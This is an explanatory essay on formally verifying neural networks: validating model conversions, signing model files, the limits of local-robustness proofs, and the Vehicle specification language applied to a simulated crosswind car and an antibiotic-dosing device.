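The easiest check is differential testing, which runs two versions of a network on the same inputs and compares their outputs, as the Purdue team did. If the outputs agree on 10,000 random inputs, the true rate of disagreement for inputs of that kind is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. This bound does not apply to other kinds of input.

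For example, suppose a converter drops the ReLU from h₂ in the running example, so that h₂ = x₁ − x₂. In the original square, x₁ is never below x₂, so the two versions agree on every input. On the wider region, their margins differ by up to 0.2 on a quarter of the inputs, so even ten random tests would probably find the error.

The team also has to set a tolerance. The Purdue researchers used 10⁻⁷, but the program that generated their random networks uses 10⁻³ for its own comparisons. The error budget is a better guide because it is the amount of deviation the proof allows.

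#### Translation validation

Translation validation proves that one particular conversion was correct. The converter itself can contain bugs, as long as the validator catches any that affect the result. For the batch-normalisation example, the trained layer computes

3 · (2x + 0.5 − 1.5) / 2 + 0.2 = 3x − 1.3.

The converter's merged layer has a weight of 3 and a bias of −1.3. The two formulas are identical, so the conversion is correct for every x in exact arithmetic. If the converter had forgotten to subtract the mean of 1.5, the bias would be 0.95 and the validator would reject the file.

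Simple algebra isn't enough when a conversion deliberately changes the function, as quantisation does. The validator then has to prove a limit on the difference between the original network f and the converted network g:

for all x in the region: |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ.

Cordeiro and colleagues call this property local equivalence. A verifier can search for an input that violates it, and the new version of VNN-LIB can express such queries about two networks. The proved value of δ then counts against the error budget.

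This is the best remedy for a small network, since the team has to check only the files it ships. It becomes harder further along the pipeline. The validator needs a precise definition of both formats, and ONNX lacks one. For a compiled program, it also needs a model of the processor's instructions. Code for a TPU or a phone's graphics processor is especially hard to check because it runs many steps in parallel.

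#### Proving the converter's rules

Another option is to prove the converter's rewriting rules once, so that every later conversion can use them. One such rule is

ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x).

A converter might use the rule ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x), which holds for every x if c is zero or positive, but not if c is negative. With c = −1 and x = 2, the left side is 0 and the right side is −2. Trying to prove the rule would reveal the missing condition. But the converter's code could still apply a correct rule in the wrong place, and a rule that is true of real numbers can change the rounding on a device.

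Proofs of simplification rules alone would have prevented at most 14 of the 100 tf2onnx problems in the Purdue study, because only those arose while the converter was simplifying the graph. Another 70 arose when it replaced TensorFlow's operations with ONNX's. Proving that step correct would require exact definitions of the operations on both sides.

#### Signing the files

A correct proof doesn't help if someone later installs a different file. A cryptographic hash makes such a swap detectable. It is a short number computed from the file that, for all practical purposes, changes whenever any bit of the file changes. The team signs the hash with a private key, and the device uses the matching public key to check the file before running it.

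The verifier read the ONNX file, so signing only the .tflite file does not connect it to the proof. The team also has to sign a record that contains the hashes of both files, the property, the certificate, and the result of the comparison or translation validation. If an ONNX model keeps its weights in separate files, the record must also include those files' hashes, or someone could replace the weights without changing the ONNX file's hash.

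The ONNX project signs its software packages, which helps users confirm that they have the genuine tools. Its security notes do not describe a signature for users' models, so a team has to add one itself. A signature proves who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not prove that the model was converted correctly.

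## Do the properties that can be proved amount to safety?

Even if the device runs the right file and its rounding errors stay within the budget, a checked proof shows only that the deployed program satisfies the property somebody wrote down. How much this contributes to safety depends on the property.

The ACAS Xu rules and local robustness around a known image both concern single outputs of a network, whereas a system requirement, such as "the vehicle does not leave the road", concerns the behaviour of the whole machine over time. People who think proofs can establish safety usually point to controllers, because engineers can write down what a controller must do. Critics point to networks that process camera images, because nobody knows how to write down such requirements for them.

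### Why "every image of a pedestrian" has no definition

For a classifier that detects pedestrians, the obvious property to prove is that it labels every image of a pedestrian "pedestrian". Proving this requires a formula that specifies those images by their pixel values, and nobody has one. A pedestrian may wear a raincoat, push a pram or stand half hidden behind a van, and each of these changes thousands of pixels in a different way. Such a formula would itself be a perfect classifier, which would make the network unnecessary.

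Cordeiro and colleagues call the set of inputs that a network will receive in operation the data manifold. They see no reason to require any particular behaviour outside this set, but the set usually has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers therefore use small regions around the images they have. For example, *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) describes verifying a property for all "reasonable" inputs as the ideal, but uses a small box around each test image because the set of reasonable inputs is so hard to define.

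The paper also explains how to interpret the resulting percentages. If a verifier proves the property in the neighbourhoods of 80 out of 100 test images, and an attack finds violations in the neighbourhoods of 12 others, the property holds in between 80 and 88 of the 100 neighbourhoods. This range applies only to those neighbourhoods, so it puts no limit on how many pedestrians the camera will miss on a new road.

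The boxes leave out most ordinary variation. If a white digit on a black background moves one pixel to the side, some pixels along its edge change from 0 to 1. A box that lets every pixel change by 0.3 does not contain the shifted image, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found in experiments that the verified regions around reference images were too small to cover the test images.

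Robustness also doesn't require the classifier's output to be correct. A classifier that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy would detect this failure because it counts only correct outputs, but measuring it requires labelled images. Requiring robustness for every possible input isn't a workable alternative, because two images on opposite sides of a class boundary can be almost identical, so no useful classifier meets the requirement. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker version that exempts inputs near the boundary. A network that satisfies it can still be wrong with high confidence.

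Geng and colleagues propose describing a class by the network's behaviour. A neural activation pattern records which hidden units are typically active and which are inactive when the network processes, say, an image of a 7. The property to be proved is that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 7. The set of inputs sharing a pattern can be much larger than a box around one image, and the patterns covered 84% of the MNIST data.

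However, the pattern comes from the network the team wants to check. If the network has learned to treat some lampposts as pedestrians, those lampposts can produce the pedestrian pattern and the proof can still succeed. Local robustness remains the usual choice. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) reports that nearly all existing work uses neighbourhoods of data points, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still describes local robustness as a frequently studied property of image classifiers.

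The critics are therefore right about classifiers that use camera images. A proof of local robustness is useful against tampering and small amounts of sensor noise, but very weak evidence that a classifier will recognise a pedestrian who looks unlike those in its training data.

### From single answers to collisions

The ACAS Xu rules avoid this problem because the network's five inputs are physical measurements. But a network can follow such a rule at every moment and still let two aircraft collide. For example, if an intruder was directly ahead, a network that alternated between "weak left" and "weak right" would obey a rule against advising "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would fly more or less straight on.

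Proofs about a network's single answers cannot replace a check of the closed loop, in which the network's advice changes the aircraft's position and the new position becomes the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most work on the ACAS Xu networks had considered only single answers. To check the closed loop, they divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions. Where they could not prove safety, they refined the cells until they found encounters that also ended in collision in the original system, before its states were divided into cells. Their result concerns networks that compress an early prototype, so it does not show that the system in service is unsafe.

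In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues studied closed loops in which a C program calls a neural network. In their test case, Racetrack, a vehicle must cross a grid to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. At each step, the program gets an acceleration from the network and then moves the vehicle.

Christakis and colleagues made two analysers exchange results. One works out which positions and speeds are possible when the program calls the network, and the other works out which accelerations the network can then output. Without this exchange, the program analysis would have to allow for any acceleration, so it couldn't rule out a crash, and the network analysis would have to allow for positions that the vehicle can never reach.

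The exchange has to preserve enough detail. If the network can choose only moves 1 and 7, a program analyser that can store a single range has to allow moves 2 to 6 as well. This was too imprecise to prove safety in Racetrack, so the team used a method that can store several separate ranges.

The networks were trained with TensorFlow and Torch. In the main experiments, the analysis proved for the vast majority of starting positions that the vehicle reaches the goal without crashing, even when the program sometimes discarded the network's output. But the proof covers only runs of up to 50 steps.

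### The embedding gap

A requirement for a vehicle refers to metres and seconds, but a network usually receives numbers that its designers have rescaled. Suppose a program divides the speed by 50, so that 0 to 50 metres per second becomes 0 to 1. An engineer wants to check a braking rule for speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second and writes 20 ≤ x ≤ 30 for the network's input x. The verifier then checks speeds of 1,000 to 1,500 metres per second. It may well prove the rule for that range, but the proof does not cover the speeds the engineer wanted to check.

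Adding the correct overall range, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, makes the mistake harder to notice. No number satisfies both this range and the mistaken condition, so there is no counterexample and the verifier reports the property as proved.

Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this difference between quantities in the world and the network's number vectors. The gap also affects inputs that are not measurements. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", the usual query allows every number in between, so the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.5, which stands for neither. One can restrict the input to exactly 0 or 1, but ten such inputs already have 1,024 combinations.

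#### Three lemmas

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the argument connecting a proof about a network to a requirement for a whole system into three lemmas. Here, f is the trained network and s is the surrounding program, including its model of the world. The embedding function e turns measurements into network inputs, and u turns the network's outputs back into meaningful quantities. A small circle between functions means that they run from right to left.

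| Lemma | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Network property | Ξ(f) | The trained network obeys a rule about its own input and output numbers |
| Solution property | for all g: Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e) | Any network that obeys this rule also obeys a rule in real units, once the conversions are included |
| Program property | for all h: Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)) | Any component that obeys the rule in real units keeps the whole system safe |

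Together they prove Ψ(s(u ∘ f ∘ e)), the requirement for the complete system. A verifier can prove the network property, and a proof assistant suits the program property. A mistake in the units would appear in the solution property.

#### A car in a crosswind

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) work through these lemmas for a simulated car on a straight road six metres wide. At each time step, a network with three fully connected layers takes the current and previous sensor readings of the car's sideways position and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The program property is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind speed changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres.

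Let r₁ be the current reading, r₀ the previous one and y the network's output. The solution property requires that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25 metres,

−1.25 < y + 2r₁ − r₀ < 1.25.

The expression in the middle predicts the car's next position. The car has just moved by about r₁ − r₀. If it moved by the same amount again, it would reach 2r₁ − r₀, and the network's correction adds y. The property keeps this prediction within 1.25 metres of the centre. Errors in the two readings can shift the true value by up to 0.75 metres, and a change in the wind can add another metre. The car is therefore at most 3 metres from the centre, which is half the width of the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the same argument applies to the following step. If the car starts safely, it stays on the road at every later step, not only for the first 50.

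The embedding function maps positions from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1, so the network receives z = (r + 4)/8. In these units both inputs lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the property becomes

2.75 < y + 16z₁ − 8z₀ < 5.25.

Suppose an engineer converts the input range but forgets to convert the second condition, leaving −1.25 < y + 2z₁ − z₀ < 1.25. A network that always outputs −0.5 would pass the check, because 2z₁ − z₀ stays between about −0.72 and 1.72. The car would accelerate steadily to one side and leave the road within a few steps, even without wind.

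### One specification for training, checking and proof

Daggitt and colleagues designed the language Vehicle to prevent such mistakes. The engineer writes the property once, in metres, and includes the conversion to network inputs. Without such a tool, the engineer has to write the property separately for the training software, the verifier and the proof assistant, and judge informally whether the three versions agree.

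The Vehicle compiler produces all three from the same specification. For training, it uses a differentiable logic to generate a loss in TensorFlow. For checking, it replaces every quantity in metres with the network's inputs and outputs and passes the resulting queries to Marabou. The crosswind property becomes two queries, one for each limit. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres so the engineer can see where on the road the network fails.

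The proof assistant, Agda, treats the network as an unknown function and assumes that it has the property. Daggitt and colleagues chose this design because the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had only a few hundred neurons. Vehicle also stores a hash of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches, and Agda rejects the proof until Marabou has checked the new file.

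The developers also proved in Agda that the loss and the queries express the same property in a general sense, which addresses the mismatches between training and verification that Cordeiro and colleagues describe. But users must still trust Marabou's answers and the compiler. Vehicle's connections to training software and verifiers alone contain about 60,000 lines of Haskell. Vehicle also assumes real-number arithmetic and can check only what Marabou supports, which excludes properties that multiply unknown quantities together.

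### A device that doses an antibiotic

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends Vehicle to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra and repeats the crosswind proof in each. It then uses Rocq for a simulated medical device that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic. The device's network takes the current concentration of the drug and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs only the dose. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and about 9,000 parameters. The program property is that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives.

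The model treats the body as a single container that absorbs the drug at one rate and eliminates it at another. After each dose the concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The device waits at least that long between doses, so the contributions of all earlier doses are already falling when it gives the next one. The concentration can then never exceed its current value C plus the peak from the new dose D, and the network only has to satisfy

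C + peak(D) ≤ C_safe.

With the constants in the published Rocq file, the concentration limit is 30, and a dose raises the concentration by at most about 0.0415 times the dose. A patient whose concentration is 20 can therefore receive a dose of up to about 240, in the model's units. Marabou checked the network, and a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines extends the result to any number of doses.

The checked property covers adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms and whose temperature and white blood cell count fall within similar limits. The theorem also assumes that the patient's absorption and elimination rates are known and constant. Vancomycin leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, so the elimination rate can fall during an illness, and the device could then exceed the limit despite the proof.

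The theorem also does not establish that the treatment works. A network that gave every patient a tiny dose would satisfy it without curing anyone. Daggitt and colleagues built their network to show that the specification can be met, and they do not present the network as ready for patients.

The published files also show how easily the parts of such a proof can become inconsistent. The example command for the verifier gives the absorption and elimination constants as 3.5 and 4.5, but the Rocq file has 4.5 and 3.5. This is probably a misprint, but a check with the constants swapped would permit doses about 29% too large.

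A smaller mismatch arises because the team had to adapt the property to Marabou's limitations with strict inequalities. In the printed Rocq file, when a patient's concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network must output a dose greater than 0 but below 0.001. If the concentration is exactly at the limit, any such dose pushes it over, by at most about 0.00004. This excess is medically irrelevant, but the premise of the main theorem allows none, so the printed properties do not quite imply that premise.

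### When the sensor is a camera

The crosswind proof assumes that the position sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. For a simple sensor, the manufacturer may be able to guarantee such a limit. If the car instead uses a camera and a second network to find its position, the assumption has to hold for every image of a road, a set as hard to define as every image of a pedestrian. Daggitt and colleagues accept that Vehicle is not easy to apply to computer vision, and say that statistical guarantees for networks used as sensors complement their own work.

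A statistical guarantee is much weaker than the assumption it would replace. Even if a team finds no error above 0.25 metres in 3,000 independent test images, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than one image in 1,000 has such an error. At ten images per second, an error that large could still occur about every 100 seconds.

Defenders can answer that the proof makes the question easier. Engineers can ask whether the car's position error stays below 25 centimetres, rather than whether a car with a neural network is safe in general. They can measure that error on a test track, and they know exactly what the proof guarantees if it stays below the limit. This is an advantage over testing alone, but most of the risk remains in the camera.

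The examples are also very simple. Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy scenario and note that a real controller would have to follow a route and avoid obstacles as well. They suggest designing systems so that engineers can verify the safety-critical properties while the network is free to optimise everything else. This seems realistic for a dosing limit or a speed limit, but for a car in traffic it requires a model of how other people drive, which may be as hard to obtain as a definition of a pedestrian.

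### What evidence would change minds?

Critics would have to reconsider if researchers could describe a region of images that contained nearly all new pictures of pedestrians, taken on roads and in weather not used in training, and almost nothing else. A proof over that region would come close to the property people want. The 84% that Geng and colleagues report falls well short of this, because MNIST is one of the easiest image collections and the figure doesn't measure how many wrong images also fit the patterns.

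For controllers, the most useful evidence would come from real machines. A team could compare a car's sensor readings with an accurate external measurement and count how often the error exceeds 0.25 metres or the wind changes faster than the proof allows. If this almost never happened over a long period in varied conditions, the theorem would describe the real car well. Defenders would have to accept that their proofs cover the wrong part of the problem if it happened every day, or if verified controllers had accidents about as often as unverified ones.
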